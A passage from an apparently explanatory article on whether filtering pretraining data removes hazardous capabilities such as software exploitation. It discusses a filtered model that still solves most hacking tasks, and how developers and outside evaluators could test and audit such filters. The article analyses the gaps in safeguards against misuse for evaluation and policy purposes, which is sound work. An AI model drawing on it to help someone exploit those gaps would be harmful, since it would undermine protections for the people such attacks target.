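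The model's size offers some protection for now. According to IT之家, the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes in a standard format, far too much for an ordinary computer, and retraining the model would require much more hardware than running it. But someone who wants help with hacking may not need to retrain a model that already solves 81% of the tasks.

### Why a skill is harder to filter than a body of facts

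Finding an exploitable flaw and fixing a bug begin in much the same way. A programmer reads the code closely, works out what it will do with unexpected input, and runs it to check. A model trained on ordinary debugging will get better at these steps without reading anything about attacks. The last steps of an attack are more specialised, but they rely on a detailed understanding of how programs use memory, which is also useful for writing safe software.

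The models in Ruis and colleagues' study learned mathematical methods from a wide range of code and worked examples. If a model learns to hack in the same way, documents about hacking would contribute only a small part of the skill, and removing some of them may make little difference.

Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder because a model can acquire a skill from its own attempts, leaving no hazardous document for a filter to remove. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro this way on hundreds of kinds of task. It left out security tasks, but the remaining coding tasks still rewarded the model for planning over many steps, using tools and persisting after a failure.

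Moonshot's test also gave the model source code and a hint that covered most of what was specific to each flaw, so filtering could only affect the model's general knowledge of techniques. A closed-book quiz about security might have shown a much larger drop. O'Brien and colleagues saw the same pattern in biology, where their filtered models did badly from memory but well with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

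Another possible explanation is how the filter defined security-related text. Such text is scattered through bug reports, release notes and discussions of faulty code, and nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of it the company removed. Roland and colleagues' results suggest that filtering cybersecurity text early and thoroughly does remove some ability, but they measured how well models predict writing about security, which is very different from breaking into a program.

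A developer could distinguish between these explanations by training several copies of a small model, each with a wider filter than the last, and testing each copy on ordinary programming and on exploitation. If exploitation scores fell well before programming scores as the filter widened, Moonshot's filter was probably too narrow or applied too late. If both scores fell together, the skills would be too closely connected for any useful filter to separate them.

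Biology depends more on facts, but it isn't purely a matter of recall. Anthropic's difficulties were with biology and chemistry, where a capable model can also reason from general knowledge and read papers. The distinction between facts and skills helps predict which filters will work on a model that answers from memory, but it is less useful for an agent that can look things up.

### What outsiders would need to check a filter

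Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director and one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Goldman that the large companies could afford to run filtering experiments, "and who knows if they do it". She said they keep pretraining details secret to protect their competitive position and because of copyright risks.

A comparison with an unfiltered baseline would be the most useful thing for a company to disclose, and it could be done with models smaller than frontier scale. At $4 per GPU-hour, a full training run in O'Brien and colleagues' study would cost roughly $62,000, a small sum for a large developer. One pair of small models wouldn't prove that the filter worked at full size, but pairs of several sizes would at least show how its effect changes with model size. Moonshot already has a full-size unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro and could let a government institute test it alongside the released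 model, under conditions that keep the weights secure.

An outside evaluator would also need to know what the company removed at each stage of training, and what share of the hazardous text the filter missed. Publishing the list of terms could help an attacker, so the company might share it only with the institute. The evaluator should then use tests that the filter's designers have not seen, retrain the model, and give it a search tool. The results should include the number of tasks and the margin of error, which would have made Moonshot's 9.5-point difference much easier to judge.

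None of this would prove that the company used the filter on the model it released. An evaluator could check that by planting documents about invented subjects in the corpus before filtering. One set would look hazardous enough for the filter to remove, and the other would be harmless enough for it to keep. Both would repeat their made-up facts often enough for a model to learn them. If the finished model could recall facts from the harmless set but not the other, the filter probably removed text that looked hazardous in the same way. If it could recall facts from neither, the planted documents may never have reached the training data. A dishonest company could still recognise the planted documents and treat them differently, so the evaluator would also need access to the company's data records.

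A user who gets no answer to a dangerous question from a closed model can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, the model refuses to share it, or a classifier blocked the answer. Only an evaluator with access to the model without its safeguards can distinguish these cases. Anyone with enough hardware can test an open-weight model, although its weights don't show what the developer left out of the training data.

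The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models and lists filtering training data as an example of a safety measure. Companies that follow the chapter have to make their safety measures robust to attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. They also have to describe their measures and test results in a report to the EU's AI Office and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators.

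The code doesn't require companies to filter data, train an unfiltered baseline or estimate a filter's recall. They need to publish a summary of the report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the AI Office may get a lot of information about a filter that other researchers never see.
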